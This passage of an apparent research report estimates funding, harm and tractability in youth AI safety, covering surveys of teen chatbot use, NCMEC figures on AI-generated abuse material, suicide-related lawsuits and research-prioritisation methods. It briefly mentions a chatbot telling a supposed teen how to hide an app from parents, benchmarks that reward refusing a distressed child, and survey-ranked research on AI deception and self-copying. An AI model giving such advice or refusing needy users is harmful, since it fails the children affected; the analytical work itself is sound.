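Company product teams may well outspend all these groups. OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety in EMEA* mentions a system that predicts users' ages, parental controls and special rules for how models treat under-18s. OpenAI doesn't say what these cost. A grant for youth safety may not fund research. One recipient in the same announcement is an Italian charity whose AI-based mental health platform for teenagers is a new service that will itself need testing.

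### What industry money does to independence

The Youth AI Safety Institute takes money from Anthropic, Pinterest and the OpenAI Foundation, the nonprofit that controls OpenAI. Euronews (2026) notes that the Institute intends to hold these companies to account. Common Sense Media compares the Institute's work to crash tests for cars, but the funders have different incentives. Insurers pay for the best-known private crash tests in the United States and save money when cars are safer, while AI companies sell the products that the Institute tests.

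The Institute says it alone decides on its standards, research and evaluations, and has full editorial control over what it publishes. It also bars current employees and affiliates of its funders from its board of advisers. These rules should stop a company from rewriting a report, but staff may still worry about the next grant or choose topics that companies find comfortable. The launch announcement names the funders without giving amounts, so outsiders can't tell how much the Institute would lose if one of them left.

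Common Sense Media has still criticised its funders' products. According to Euronews, it found that ChatGPT's alerts about suicide or self-harm often arrived more than 24 hours after the conversation. Its report on ChatGPT for Teens was critical too. This is reasonable evidence that industry funding has not stopped it from criticising companies. Its independence will face a harder test if the Institute finds a problem that a company can fix only by giving up a popular feature.

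OpenAI says that teams in the charter's research programme will control their conclusions and that the programme will publish negative and inconclusive results. Without these protections, a company might withhold a study that found harm or showed that a safeguard was useless. But the teams could still lack the data they need to reach a conclusion. The coalition has asked companies to give independent researchers access to their models and data, which could do more for independence than another promise about publication.

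A funder with no stake in the industry would probably use its money best on work that companies have least reason to support, such as studies of whether prolonged AI use makes teenagers lonelier. Test prompts need independent funding less, because companies already pay to build them and other researchers can check the results.

### A low and a high figure for yearly spending

The known budgets cover only part of the field, so any total depends on assumptions. The two estimates below are of annual spending at the late-2026 rate, rounded to the nearest million dollars.

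| Spending | Low | High | Assumptions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Youth AI Safety Institute | $10 million | $20 million | Low: half the budget goes to research and testing. High: all of it does. |
| Pledges made with the charter | $2 million | $9 million | Low: the money lasts four years. High: researchers spend it all in one. |
| ROOST | $0 | $7 million | Low: its tools are general online safety. High: a quarter of its four-year budget counts. |
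| Universities and public funders | $3 million | $20 million | Low: 20 researcher-years at $150,000. High: 100 at $200,000. |
| Child-protection organisations | $0 | $20 million | Low: their AI work is a service, not research. High: a guess. |
| Company product teams | $0 | $100 million | Low: leaves out all unpublished work. High: 200 staff at $500,000 each. |
| **Total** | **$15 million** | **About $175 million** | |

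The figures for universities, child-protection organisations and companies are guesses. The company figure affects the range most, and without it the high total falls to about $76 million. If a company disclosed how many people work on the safety of young users, that would narrow the range more than any further search for grants.

All else equal, Cotton-Barratt's formula makes an extra dollar look about 12 times as valuable with the low total as with the high one. The low total suits a project that mainly adds to public knowledge, since secret company work doesn't add to it. For a project to make chatbots safer, the high total is more suitable because product teams may already be doing the same thing.

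Both totals are too broad to use for a narrow problem such as the safety of image generators, since most of the money in the low total pays for tests of chatbots and apps. The totals will also go out of date quickly. The Institute and the charter pledges did not exist at the start of 2026, and without them the low total would be $3 million.

### Which parts are filling up

Research on harmful conversations is getting crowded fastest. A newcomer who wants to test chatbots on short English prompts will compete with about a dozen benchmarks, an institute with a large budget and the companies' own teams. Researchers have neglected real conversations, use over weeks or months, less-studied languages, and cases where a child mentions that someone is hurting them. These are harder to study, and much of the work depends on access to private data. A researcher who already has that access, perhaps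 through a school or a clinic, has an unusual advantage.

Some problems within sexual exploitation get more research than others. Specialist organisations and shared software for detecting abuse material already exist, so another detection tool may duplicate existing work. Tests of whether chatbots help groomers and blackmailers are also starting to appear, and apgard ai plans to release one. Far fewer outside researchers study how to stop image models from producing abuse material, partly because the law limits what they can test. CAREBench, for example, leaves out explicit material. Prevention in image models therefore still looks neglected in public research, though companies may be doing more of it privately.

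Effects on learning and development are the most neglected part of youth safety research, at least for questions about long-term harm. The models tested in KORA scored only 14% on "cognitive atrophy", the risk that children stop practising skills because AI does the work. This score is based on the models' responses, so it doesn't show how AI affects children's learning. To measure that, researchers must compare children who use AI in different ways and follow them for years.

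Some of that work is starting. The charter pledges are for research on AI and child development, and the Institute also plans studies. Estonia has introduced ChatGPT in its schools, and researchers there and at Stanford are studying the effects with OpenAI, according to OpenAI's *Advancing youth safety and opportunity through global leadership*. But if the pledges last four years, they will provide only about $2 million a year for the whole subject. That could pay for a few good studies, but probably not for ones that follow large groups of children in many countries until they grow up.

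## Estimating the harm to young people

Few researchers study how AI affects children over many years, but filling that gap is worthwhile only if the harm is large enough. One way to estimate harm is to multiply four numbers:

harm = number exposed × share harmed because of the AI × severity × duration

- **Number exposed** is how many young people meet the risk in a year, such as teenagers who turn to a chatbot when they are upset.
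- **Share harmed because of the AI** is the fraction of them who end up worse off than they would have been without it.
- **Severity** is how much of a person's healthy life the harm takes away while it lasts, from 0 (none) to 1 (all of it).
- **Duration** is how many years the harm lasts.

The harm is measured in years of healthy life lost. Suppose a million teenagers are exposed to a risk, 1% of them are harmed, and each loses a tenth of their health for six months. The harm is 1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.1 × 0.5 = 500 years of healthy life lost. A tenfold error in any one number makes the estimate wrong by a factor of ten, so the estimate's accuracy depends most on the least certain number.

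### Why the second number is the hardest

Estimating the share of teenagers harmed because of the AI requires knowing how the same teenagers would have done without it, which nobody can observe. Comparing users with non-users is a poor substitute, because troubled teenagers may be more likely to seek out chatbots.

Suppose 100 out of 1,000 teenagers are lonely, and 60 of those 100 use a chatbot for company. Of the other 900, 90 do. A survey would find that 40% of users are lonely, compared with fewer than 5% of non-users, even if no chatbot had made anyone lonelier.

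Lonely or vulnerable young people do seem to be more drawn to chatbots. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) cites a study in which 90% of students using a companion chatbot were lonely, compared with 53% in similar student groups. *I am here for you* (2025) reports that chatbots with a relational style appeal especially to socially and emotionally vulnerable adolescents. *Generative AI Use and Depressive Symptoms Among US Adults* surveyed 20,847 people and found that daily users had 30% higher odds of at least moderate depression, but despite its size it can't show whether the AI use or the depression came first.

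Chatbots may also help some people while harming others. *Perceived support from AI chatbots and loneliness among higher vocational college students* surveyed students three times. Those who felt supported by a chatbot tended to be less lonely later, but they also tended to become more anxious about dealing with people, which predicted more loneliness. If a chatbot made three teenagers in 100 lonelier and three less lonely, the average would not change, and even a good experiment might show no effect.

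Whether an estimate should count only the harm or weigh it against the benefit depends on the decision it informs. Someone who wants to ban companion chatbots for minors needs to weigh both, because a ban would also affect the teenagers who benefit. Someone working on safer replies can count only the teenagers who are worse off, since better replies could help them without taking anything from the others.

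The table ranks the main kinds of evidence by how well they can show that AI caused a harm, with the strongest first.

| Evidence | What it can establish | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Experiments | Whether giving people a chatbot changes an outcome on average | Usually short, and nobody can ethically assign teenagers to dangerous replies |
| Cohort studies, which follow the same people over time | Whether chatbot use or the problem came first | Something else may cause both, and people drop out |
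| Usage logs | What people typed and how often | No view of life outside the app, and companies control access |
| Surveys at one point in time | How common a use or problem is, and which go together | Can't separate cause from effect |
| Lawsuits | How a failure may have happened in one case | Allegations, with no way to work out a rate |
| Test accounts | How a product responds to a supposed child | No real child takes part |

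The order would be different for estimating how many young people are exposed, because a survey of a representative sample is far more useful for that than an experiment on a few hundred volunteers.

### AI-generated abuse material

It is easier to show that AI caused harm when someone uses it to make a sexual image of a child, because that image would not otherwise exist, but counting the children affected is much harder.

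In the United States, the National Center for Missing & Exploited Children (NCMEC) runs the CyberTipline, which takes reports of suspected exploitation from the public and from online companies. NCMEC counted 4,700 reports with some link to generative AI in 2023. Its *2025 CyberTipline Report* gives a total of 1.5 million for 2025, which NCMEC's *The Work Never Stops* (2026) breaks down.

| Type of report | Approximate number |
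|---|---|
| Sent by Amazon AI Services, with no information that police could act on | 1,100,000 |
| Users altering abuse files with AI tools, without written prompts | 145,000 |
| Some AI link, but too little information to say what | 133,000 |
| Users trying to generate abuse material from uploaded images and prompts | 30,000 |
| Other abuse material found in AI training data | 12,000 |
| Users generating or possessing AI-generated abuse material | 7,000 |
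| Other exploitation, such as grooming by chat | 3,000 |

Amazon's reports came from scanning data meant for training AI models. About 182,000 of the rest, roughly an eighth of the headline figure, involved someone possessing, making or trying to make AI-generated abuse material. Both figures count reports rather than children. NCMEC has identified just over 275 victims of AI-generated abuse material since it began tracking AI in 2023. The headline figure is more than 5,000 times as large, though 275 is a minimum because many victims never come to the attention of the police.

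Report counts also rise when companies look harder or the law requires more reporting. Online platforms sent 8,480 reports of child sex trafficking in 2023 and 105,877 in 2025, and NCMEC attributes the increase to a new law that made these reports mandatory. The 126,597 reports that OpenAI's *Trust & transparency* lists for the first half of 2026 are similarly hard to interpret, because offenders may be misusing its products more or OpenAI may be catching more of them. The Internet Watch Foundation, the British hotline, found a record number of AI-generated abuse videos in 2025, over half of them in its most severe category, according to CBS News' *AI videos of child sexual abuse surged to record highs in 2025*. That is worrying evidence about severity, but the count depends partly on where analysts search.

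The share of harm due to AI varies by type of case. When a pupil makes a fake nude image of a classmate, nearly all the harm is due to AI. NCMEC reports that in many cases with an identified victim, the offender was someone in the child's life who had direct access to them. Some of those offenders might have abused the child without AI, so the estimate should include only the harm the AI images added.

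Financial extortion needs similar care. NCMEC received 137 reports of it a day in 2025 and knows of at least three dozen American boys who took their own lives after criminals extorted them. It does not say how many of those crimes involved AI, so an estimate of the harm from AI that counted them all would be too high.

The total harm could be large even with few victims if each is harmed for a long time. NCMEC describes images of one child's abuse that have circulated for 20 years and have appeared more than 1.4 million times in the material it receives. A fake image could circulate for as long, and the child may have to live with knowing that it exists.

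### How many teenagers use chatbots

For conversations and schoolwork, exposure depends first on how many young people use chatbots. *How Teens Use and View AI* (McClain, Anderson and colleagues, 2026) reports a Pew Research Center survey of 1,458 Americans aged 13 to 17, conducted in autumn 2025. The sample represents teenagers who live with their parents, with a margin of error of 3.3 percentage points. Of those surveyed, 64% used chatbots, including about three in ten who did so every day. Just over half had used one for schoolwork, 16% for casual conversation and 12% for emotional support or advice.

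A newer survey, Youth AI Safety Institute's *Almost half of tweens have used an AI chatbot or companion* (2026), covers a representative sample of 1,211 Americans aged 9 to 17. Of the teenagers, 77% had used AI in their free time and 47% did so at least weekly. The survey found that 36% of nine-year-olds had also used AI in their free time, although the most popular chatbots set a minimum age of 13. Young people who had used AI the day before had spent about an hour on it.

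Estimates of emotional use are much less certain. *Nearly 2 out of 3 teens and tweens use AI chatbots* (KJZZ, 2026) reports that the JED Foundation, a mental health charity, surveyed 5,500 pupils aged 9 to 17 and found that 90% had used a chatbot. *Most tweens and teens use AI for schoolwork and emotional support* (Chatterjee, 2026) reports that 58% used chatbots for schoolwork and a similar share turned to them when sad, stressed, lonely or overwhelmed. The share who turned to them for emotional reasons is nearly five times the 12% in the Pew survey.

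Some of the difference may be real growth over the intervening year, but the wording of the questions probably matters too. One 15-year-old told the reporter he had repeatedly asked ChatGPT whether a chemistry test would ruin his grades. He might well say that he uses chatbots when stressed, without thinking of it as emotional support. Neither question separates a teenager who turned to a chatbot once from one who does so every night, which matters a lot for a harm such as dependence.

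Headline percentages can also have different denominators. The Family Online Safety Institute's *More Than Half of Teen AI Chatbot Users Use Them Daily* (2026) reports daily use by 51%, but the survey covered only teenagers who already used chatbots. Asking parents produces figures that are too low. In the Pew survey, about half of parents thought their teenager used chatbots, while 64% of teenagers said they did.

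### Self-harm and suicide

The best public figure on suicidal conversations comes from OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* (2025), which estimates that 0.15% of people who use ChatGPT in a given week have a conversation with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent.

The United States has roughly 21 million people aged 13 to 17. If 47% of them use a chatbot each week, and 0.15% of those users show such signs, then about 15,000 teenagers show them each week. OpenAI gives no breakdown by age, so this estimate assumes that the rate is the same for teenagers as for adults. It also assumes that the rate is the same on other chatbots as on ChatGPT. Multiplying by 52 would not give a yearly total, because the same teenager may appear in many weeks. The detection system also makes mistakes. OpenAI compares it to a medical test for a rare disease,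 which can flag more healthy people than sick ones.

Even a perfect count would measure distress, not harm from AI. Many of these teenagers would have been suicidal anyway, and a good reply may have helped some of them. To estimate the harm, we would need to know how often a reply made things worse. OpenAI reports that an update reduced the rate of replies that fell short of its standards by about 65%, but it doesn't give the original rate. The updated model met those standards in 91% of test conversations about suicide and self-harm. OpenAI chose difficult conversations for this test, so the other 9% is not the failure rate in ordinary use. The clinicians who graded replies agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time, so it isn't always clear what a good reply would be.

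Lawsuits provide more detail about individual cases. *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026) describes 13 complaints filed on two days in October 2026, eight of them by state attorneys general. Florida had already sued in June. The states mainly accuse OpenAI of calling its products safe, especially to parents, when they were harmful. A state might win on that claim without anyone estimating how many teenagers ChatGPT has harmed.

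The families' lawsuits directly address cause. The parents of Adam Raine, who died by suicide at 16, allege that ChatGPT encouraged him to do it. OpenAI denies this and attributes the harm at least partly to his misuse of the product, according to Hindustan Times' *From murders to suicides*. In LBCI's *Lebanese family sues OpenAI over death of 15-year-old Mathias Habib* (2026), the parents say their son had no history of mental health problems and used ChatGPT only occasionally for nearly three years. They allege that, 23 days before he died, he talked to the chatbot about ending his life and it alerted no one.

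If a court accepts that account, it will be evidence that the danger extends to teenagers who were not already unwell. But these are allegations, and families don't always know about a teenager's distress. Such cases also reach court only after something has gone terribly wrong, so they leave out teenagers whom a chatbot persuaded to call a helpline. Court records may show in detail how safeguards failed, but not how often they fail or work.

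### Companionship and loneliness

In the JED survey, young people who used chatbots for companionship or when distressed reported more loneliness and less resilience, and were more likely to have a history of suicidal thoughts and attempts. Kayla Anderson, who leads research at JED, told Chatterjee that it is unclear whether AI use contributes to poor mental health or whether students in distress turn to AI. Some of the suicidal thoughts and attempts may also predate the chatbot use.

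Studies that follow people over time have produced conflicting results. Anne Maheux, a psychologist at the University of North Carolina, and her colleagues followed middle schoolers in one state and found that those who used chatbots for companionship grew lonelier, KJZZ reports. Maheux suggests that chatbots relieve distress in the moment but keep young people from learning to cope with it. The study had not been published as of October 2026, and the news reports don't give the size of the effect.

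*Generative Artificial Intelligence Use and Adolescent Mental Health* (Nagata, Hur and colleagues, 2026), a review of the research, describes a study of Chinese adolescents that points the other way. Anxiety and depression predicted later dependence on AI, but dependence did not predict worse mental health. Both studies could be right, because one measured companionship and loneliness while the other measured dependence, anxiety and depression. The review found that symptoms more often came before heavy use than after it, but most of the studies it covered questioned people only once, and many were of adults.

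The most detailed figures come from *Living with AI Companions* (Zhang, Zhao and colleagues, 2026), which surveyed 1,182 users of Character.AI, 439 of whom answered again about a year later. People who used the chatbots intensively at the start tended to continue, and continued use was associated with slightly lower well-being. Most of that association disappeared once the researchers accounted for how much time people spent with others in person.

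The effect was small. Someone whose initial use was one standard deviation above average (more intensive than about 84% of users) later scored about 0.03 standard deviations lower on well-being through this route. Zhang and colleagues also measured later chatbot use, time with other people and later well-being in the same survey, so unhappy people may have withdrawn from friends first and then talked to chatbots more. Over 60% of the original participants did not return, and the study covered Character.AI users in general, not teenagers.

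An experiment can rule out the possibility that lonelier people are just more likely to choose chatbots. In a 21-day trial described in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets*, researchers assigned 183 people either to chat daily with an AI companion or to play word games. Four weeks after the trial ended, the word games had proved more habit-forming. This is evidence against calling companions addictive for most people, although people assigned a companion may form less of a habit than people who seek one out.

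*Human-like conversational agents as social partners* summarises a longer trial, lasting several weeks, in which some people got short-term relief, while heavy or emotionally expressive users tended to show more reliance and loneliness. Even in a trial, people usually decide how heavily to use a chatbot, so the result for heavy users could reflect differences between them and other users that existed before the trial.

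### Learning

Exposure is clearer for schoolwork. In the Pew survey, 10% of teenagers said they did all or most of their schoolwork with a chatbot's help, which would be about 2 million Americans. Another 21% did some of it that way.

These figures measure pupils' use of AI but not its effect on their learning. A pupil who asks a chatbot for practice questions may give the same survey answer as one who hands in an essay it wrote. McClain and colleagues also found that 59% of teenagers thought pupils at their school regularly used AI to cheat, but this measures what teenagers believe about their classmates rather than how many cheat.

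OpenAI's *Why teens deserve access to safe AI* (2026) argues the opposite. It reports that nearly nine in ten teenagers on ChatGPT use it in a given week for learning, information, skill-building or productivity, a category broad enough to include looking up a football score. OpenAI also mentions "promising gains" from Study Mode, which guides pupils towards an answer with questions, but gives no figures. Nagata and colleagues found that people who use AI for learning have similar or better mental health than others, which is reassuring but isn't evidence of what they learn.

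A suitable experiment would give some classes an ordinary chatbot, others a chatbot that holds back answers, and others neither. All the students would then take a test without AI, and another months later to see whether any difference lasted.

Months of schooling would be a better unit for this kind of harm than years of healthy life, since a pupil who never learns to write an argument is not ill. If a tenth of those 2 million teenagers finished the year one month behind because of AI, the loss would be 200,000 months of schooling. If chatbots helped as many pupils as they held back, and by the same amount, the net loss would be zero. There is too little evidence to choose between these figures.

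### Whether the alarm exceeds the evidence

*LLMs and Childhood Safety* (Jiao, Chen and colleagues, 2025), a systematic review, separates what parents fear from what researchers have documented. It began with 108 references on children and AI and kept 57 for detailed analysis. Parents mostly can't see the things they worry about, which include unsuitable content, loss of privacy, stereotypes and emotional dependence. The review cites a survey in which 58% of pupils aged 12 to 18 had used ChatGPT for schoolwork but only 30% of parents knew.

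That separation is useful, though some examples fall between the two groups. Jiao and colleagues list under parents' concerns a case in which Snapchat's chatbot told a user posing as a teenager how to hide an app from their parents. This is more than a fear, because the chatbot did give the advice, but it isn't a documented harm to a child, because no teenager took part. An estimate should count such cases as evidence of how a product behaves, and look elsewhere for evidence that children act on the advice.

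Some critics think the reaction is stronger than the evidence supports. Writing for the think tank ITIF, Ambrose (2026) argues in *How Policymakers Should (and Shouldn't) Address Chatbot Safety for Children* that every new technology produces a rush to protect children. By August 2026, US states had introduced nearly 100 bills about chatbots. Ambrose thinks many of them copy policies that failed for social media, such as age checks for all users and outright bans, which cut children off from the benefits.

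Some of the evidence supports this view, especially on addiction. Only 11% of the teenage users in the Youth AI Safety Institute's survey said they enjoyed AI "a lot", and only 4% of young people named ChatGPT as the platform they couldn't live without. Widespread addiction seems unlikely given these answers, though they don't rule out a small group of teenagers who depend heavily on chatbots. Ambrose still accepts that child suicides and violent incidents show a clear need for rules, and recommends more research, parental controls and safeguards for conversations about suicide.

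The usual reply is that society waited for proof about social media and the delay harmed children. Reed calls them the "crash-test dummies" of the past two decades. The legal consequences also came late. Meta did not settle the states' claims over teenagers until August 2026. Reed prefers the comparison with children's pyjamas. Within a decade of federal fire tests, deaths from burning children's clothes fell from one a week to two a year.

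The comparison supports testing products before children use them, but it is less helpful for estimating harm, because a death from burning clothes has an obvious cause and officials could track the number of such deaths over time. Reed also writes that too many conversations with AI companions have led to dependency, self-harm or suicide. The plaintiffs in the lawsuits claim this happened to particular teenagers, but no study has established how often it happens.

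The more a measure would disadvantage people who benefit from chatbots, the more proof it should require. Safer replies to a suicidal teenager would have almost no effect on other users, so they are worth having even if chatbots rarely cause a death. A ban for all minors would also affect pupils who use chatbots to study and teenagers who find some comfort in them, so it needs much better evidence about the balance of harm and benefit. Research needs little proof by this standard because it takes little away from users, and both Ambrose and Reed support more of it. A cohort study takes years, so waiting for proof of harm before starting one would mean a long delay.

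### A low and a high estimate for emotional use

The following range covers American teenagers aged 13 to 17 whose use of chatbots for emotional support makes their mental health worse over one year. It leaves out deaths.

| Number | Low | High | High ÷ low |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number exposed | 2.5 million | 12 million | 4.8 |
| Share harmed because of the AI | 0.1% | 5% | 50 |
| Severity | 0.05 | 0.15 | 3 |
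| Duration | 3 months | 1 year | 4 |
| **Years of healthy life lost** | **About 30** | **About 90,000** | **About 2,900** |

The exposure figures are 12% (from the Pew survey) and 58% (from the JED survey) of 21 million teenagers, although JED's sample also included younger children. Severity and duration are assumptions, ranging from a few months of mild anxiety to a year of mild depression.

Both the low and high estimates of the share of young people harmed are guesses. The low estimate is close to zero because the Chinese study found no effect of dependence on later mental health. The high estimate assumes that a modest part of the link in surveys such as JED's is causal. The result from Zhang and colleagues falls in between. If "poor well-being" means the lowest fifth of scores, lowering everyone's score by 0.03 standard deviations would move a little under 1% of people into that group.

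The four low figures are unlikely to all be right, and so are the four high ones. If the errors are independent and each range has a 90% chance of containing the true value, the ratios in the last column can be combined by squaring their logarithms, adding the squares, taking the square root and converting the result back from a logarithm. This gives a ratio of about 97 instead of 2,900, and a range of roughly 170 to 16,500 years of healthy life. The share harmed accounts for nearly three-quarters of the remaining uncertainty, measured as variance on the logarithmic scale.

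Deaths would need a separate estimate. If chatbots caused ten additional teenage deaths in a year, and each teenager lost about 60 years of healthy life, the total loss would be about 600 years. This is well within the range above, so a very rare harm could matter as much as a common, milder one. The lawsuits don't establish whether the true number of deaths is zero, ten or more.

A study of the share of teenagers harmed would narrow the estimate more than another survey of how many use chatbots. The highest and lowest estimates now differ 2,900-fold. Placing the share harmed between 0.5% and 1% would reduce that gap to about 115-fold, while a perfect exposure figure would reduce it only to 600-fold. Researchers could estimate the share harmed better by measuring teenagers' mental health before they start using chatbots for support and following them for several years. A company could also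 help by giving a new safeguard to a random half of its teenage users first. For example, OpenAI now reminds teenagers more often to take a break, and a staggered launch of such a feature would let researchers compare loneliness between teenagers who have it and those still waiting.

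## Judging whether more research would make progress

Only OpenAI can stagger the launch of a ChatGPT safeguard, so an outside researcher couldn't study one that way without the company's help, even with a generous grant. Tractability depends on obstacles like this as well as on how hard the question is.

### Four questions to ask

Hardly anyone can say directly what share of a problem another doubling of resources would solve, so it is easier to start with four narrower questions.

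A researcher should be able to describe the first experiment and what they would do if it failed. "Make AI good for children" doesn't suggest a first experiment, but "find out whether a chatbot replies better when it knows the user is 14" does, and several teams have already run versions of it.

One test is whether anyone can measure success. Someone who wants to reduce emotional dependence on chatbots needs a way to measure it and some idea of how large a change would matter. A convenient measure can also reward the wrong behavior, as with the benchmarks that give a chatbot a better score for refusing to talk to a distressed child.

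Can researchers get the data, participants and legal permission they need soon enough to do the study? A doctoral student who spends two years negotiating access to chat records may have no time left to study them.

One consideration is whether anyone with power over products would use the results. In the UK, someone probably would use research on detecting abuse images. Society for Computers & Law's *Ofcom raises the bar on tackling child sexual abuse material* reports that Ofcom, the online safety regulator, will require certain services to use automated tools that find previously unknown abuse material. The duties should begin in early 2027 if Parliament approves them. Ofcom is also considering whether to tell some services which technology to use. A better detector would therefore interest both the regulator and potential buyers. Evidence from outside the regulator can also influence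 such rules. IWF's *Ofcom tightens rules on child sexual abuse imagery* credits the hotline's own evidence with shaping them, although the IWF has an interest in saying so.

A project usually needs a good answer to all four questions, so the chances multiply. If each has an independent 70% chance of working out, the project has a 24% chance. Raising the weakest of the four usually helps more than improving one that is already strong. For example, a team with a brilliant method and no data would gain more from spending its next month looking for data than from refining the method.

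### How experts have scored research areas

Researchers have tried to score AI safety topics before. In *Some AI Research Areas and Their Relevance to Existential Safety* (2020), Andrew Critch scored research areas out of ten on how much they would help humanity survive, how much they would teach a researcher, and how neglected they were or would become. Dan Hendrycks and Thomas Woodside's *Open Problems in AI X-Risk* (2022) rated areas for importance, neglectedness and tractability. These scores are now mainly of historical interest, and each set reflects the opinions of only one or two people.

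O'Brien, Dolan and colleagues (2025), in *Expert Survey*, asked a larger group. Their project, run from the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS), divided technical research on AI reliability and security into 105 areas. They invited 515 researchers to rate the areas they knew, and 53 did so between December 2024 and March 2025. The researchers used a scale from 1 (strongly disagree) to 5 (strongly agree) to respond to two statements about each area:

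- **Importance:** solving the area's main problems and using the solutions would significantly reduce the risk of severe harm from AI, meaning more than 100 deaths or more than $10 billion in economic damage.
- **Tractability:** about $10 million of extra funding over two years would lead to significant, measurable progress.

O'Brien and colleagues multiplied each area's two average ratings, giving a maximum score of 25. They left out 29 areas with too few ratings and ranked the other 76. These areas ranked highest.

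| Area | Importance | Tractability | Score | People rating it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Predicting which abilities emerge as models grow | 5.00 | 4.25 | 21.25 | 3–4 |
| Testing for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons | 4.67 | 4.33 | 20.22 | 3 |
| Testing for deception, scheming, situational awareness and persuasion | 4.75 | 4.25 | 20.19 | 4 |
| Monitoring AI agents | 4.67 | 4.22 | 19.70 | 9 |
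| Testing for hacking ability | 4.50 | 4.25 | 19.13 | 4 |
| Finding hidden or unmeasured abilities | 4.38 | 4.25 | 18.59 | 16 |

Some areas scored well on importance but much lower on tractability.

| Area | Importance | Tractability |
|---|---|---|
| Controlling access to a model's weights (the numbers that make it work) | 4.75 | 2.75 |
| Securing the supply chain for hardware and software | 4.57 | 3.00 |
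| Understanding how language models reason | 5.00 | 3.50 |
| Stopping a model from copying itself elsewhere | 4.00 | 2.75 |
| Encrypting and storing weights securely | 4.50 | 3.25 |

O'Brien and colleagues think most areas like these need larger budgets and more than two years, so a low tractability score in this survey doesn't mean an area is hopeless. Even a well-designed study that follows teenagers for five years would do badly on a two-year test.

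The exact order means little. Three people gave the top area its perfect score for importance, and if one of them had answered 4 instead of 5, it would have dropped to third. Different people also rated different areas, so one area may rank below another only because its raters were stricter. Of the 53 respondents, 52 found at least one area both important and tractable, but they were rating their own specialisms and may have favoured them.

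Multiplying the ratings also understates how much tractability can vary. The average tractability ratings ran from 2.33 to 4.33, less than a twofold difference, but under Kwa's argument tractability could vary a hundredfold. The ratings measure how strongly people agree that money would help, and someone can agree just as strongly when they expect a small advance as when they expect a huge one. Because the scale starts at 1, a problem that every expert considered vitally important and completely intractable would still score 5, higher than the last area in the ranking, a branch of deep-learning theory that scored 4.67.

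None of the 105 areas is about children, but this is weak evidence about what the experts think of youth safety, because nobody asked them about it. The survey deliberately left out policy and social research, and its threshold of 100 deaths favours large disasters over harms that affect one child at a time. The closest match for unsafe chatbot replies is probably "mitigating harmful outputs", but too few people rated it to give it a score. Of the 43 respondents who described their background, 84% worked mainly in machine learning or computing. A survey of youth safety would also need psychologists, teachers and child-protection workers.

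### Scoring a single question

Scores for whole areas don't help much in choosing a project, because an area can contain both easy and impossible questions. In the 2000s, Igor Rudan and colleagues developed a method of scoring questions one at a time for the Child Health and Nutrition Research Initiative (CHNRI), which wanted a more transparent way to set research priorities.

1. The organisers decide which children, which harms and what period the exercise covers.
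2. Specialists suggest research questions, and the organisers remove duplicates.
3. Scorers work independently through a few short questions under each criterion. They answer yes (1), no (0) or undecided (0.5), and leave a blank where they don't know enough.
4. The organisers average the answers to get a score from 0 to 100 for each criterion.
5. They average the criteria to get a total. A wider group, which might include parents or health workers, can give some criteria more weight.

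There are normally five criteria. Answerability is whether the question has a clear endpoint, whether a study could reach it, and whether an ethics committee would approve the study. Effectiveness is whether the answer would lead to an intervention that works. Deliverability is whether people could put that intervention into practice at a reasonable cost. The last two are how much of the total harm the intervention could remove and whether it would help the worst-off children.

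A hypothetical scorer might compare two youth safety questions. Question A is "When do child psychologists disagree with benchmark scores for replies to distressed teenagers?" Question B is "Does using a chatbot for companionship for two years make teenagers lonelier?"

| Criterion | A | B | Reason for the difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answerability | 100 | 67 | A needs only written replies and expert graders; B needs teenagers, consent and a way to show cause |
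| Effectiveness | 50 | 50 | Neither answer is itself a remedy |
| Deliverability | 83 | 33 | Benchmark authors can change a scoring rule, but companies may resist giving up a popular feature |
| Potential to reduce harm | 33 | 83 | Companionship may affect far more teenagers |
| Fairness to the worst-off | 50 | 67 | Lonely teenagers are more likely to use companion chatbots |
| **Average** | **63** | **60** | |

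The result is nearly a tie. If the wider group decided to count reducing harm double, B would win by 64 to 58. The method shows where that choice of values affects the ranking, but can't settle it. Someone who disagrees with the ranking can point to the answer they would change.

Averaging has a serious weakness as a test of tractability. A question that nobody could answer would score 0 for answerability but still average 80 with full marks on everything else. A safer method is to set a minimum score for answerability and deliverability, and rank only the questions that pass. The standard criteria also leave out how much a study would cost and how many people are already working on the question, so the scores don't replace an estimate of marginal value.

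### When the law limits the research

The main difficulty in research on AI-generated child sexual abuse material is whether the questions can be answered. Kale and colleagues, of Carnegie Mellon University and the child-protection nonprofit Thorn, set out who is allowed to do what, mainly under US law.

| | Hold the material | Use its digital fingerprints | Train a model on it | Generate it to test a model |
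|---|---|---|---|---|
| General public | No | No | No | No |
| AI companies | Only in limited cases | Yes | Only in limited cases | No |
| Reporting hotlines | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Law enforcement | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |

Safety researchers usually test an image model by asking for something harmful and looking at the result. Here, only law enforcement can lawfully run that test, and it may lack the money or technical skill. Other restricted data is easier to work with. For instance, researchers can study confidential medical records under strict rules and, with permission, legally build a test set from them.

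The law is only one constraint. *Child Safety Necessitates New Approaches to AI Safety*, by Kale, Portnoff and colleagues, summarizes the 15 open problems and labels each with the difficulties it involves. Limits on testing affect 10 of the 15, and limits on data affect 9.

Offenders complicate 14 because they work together to get around safeguards, so a fixed set of test prompts soon goes out of date. Even a modest failure rate may also be unacceptable, because a single image can harm a child for years.

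Seven of the problems involve a risk to the researchers. Seeing abuse material can be traumatic, and people who study the online communities around these models may face harassment. A realistic budget therefore includes counselling, limits on exposure and tools that blur images. Automated testing reduces exposure, but people still need to look for failures that the software misses. These precautions slow the work down, and a supervisor may reasonably decide that a student shouldn't take it on.

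Even so, some of the open problems are suitable for ordinary research. One is whether developers can make an image model safe by removing most, but not all, of the dangerous training data. Kale and colleagues studied this using their harmless substitutes, hair colour and glasses. With 750 pictures of people in glasses, a model produced the unwanted combination about 0.1% of the time, compared with 1.5% with 1,000 pictures.

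The sharp threshold suggests that partial cleaning could work. But when the researchers deliberately tried to draw out a combination, they succeeded about 10% of the time with only 64 pictures. A developer who tested only ordinary use would have thought the model much safer than it was. Researchers can next test how the threshold changes in larger models, and can do so lawfully with the same kind of pictures. The plan and the measure are both clear, though nobody knows how well results for glasses carry over to abuse material.

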